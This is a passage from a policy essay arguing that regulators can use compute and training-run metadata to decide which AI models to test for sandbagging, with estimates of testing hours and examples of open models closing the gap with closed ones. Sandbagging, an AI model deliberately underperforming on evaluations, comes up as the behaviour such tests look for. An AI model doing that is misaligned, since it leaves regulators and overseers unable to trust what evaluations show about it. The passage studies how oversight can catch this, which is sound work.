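Regulators can get run metadata before there is a model to test. On 7 August, OpenAI first announced that Astra might be Critical, and it began releasing the model on 3 September. That left testers less than four weeks, far too little time to build a test like Zero Energy. A notice when a developer commits its chips would usually give testers months to prepare.

Metadata also helps a regulator decide which models to test. If the blue team's 48 hours per model were typical, checking the 4,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face for sandbagging would take about 192,000 hours, or more than 100 people working for a year. Checking the 81 models that researchers expect to exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028 would take about 3,900 hours, or roughly two people working for a year. For similar reasons, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* calls thresholds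 "imperfect but necessary".

In the 2026 cases, such a filter would have selected Astra, but perhaps not GPT-6.1 as a separate model. It could also miss less expensive models that catch up. On cyber tasks, AISI found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If a developer trains such a model below the threshold, or in a country that doesn't share its reports, a regulator may not learn of it until the weights appear online.
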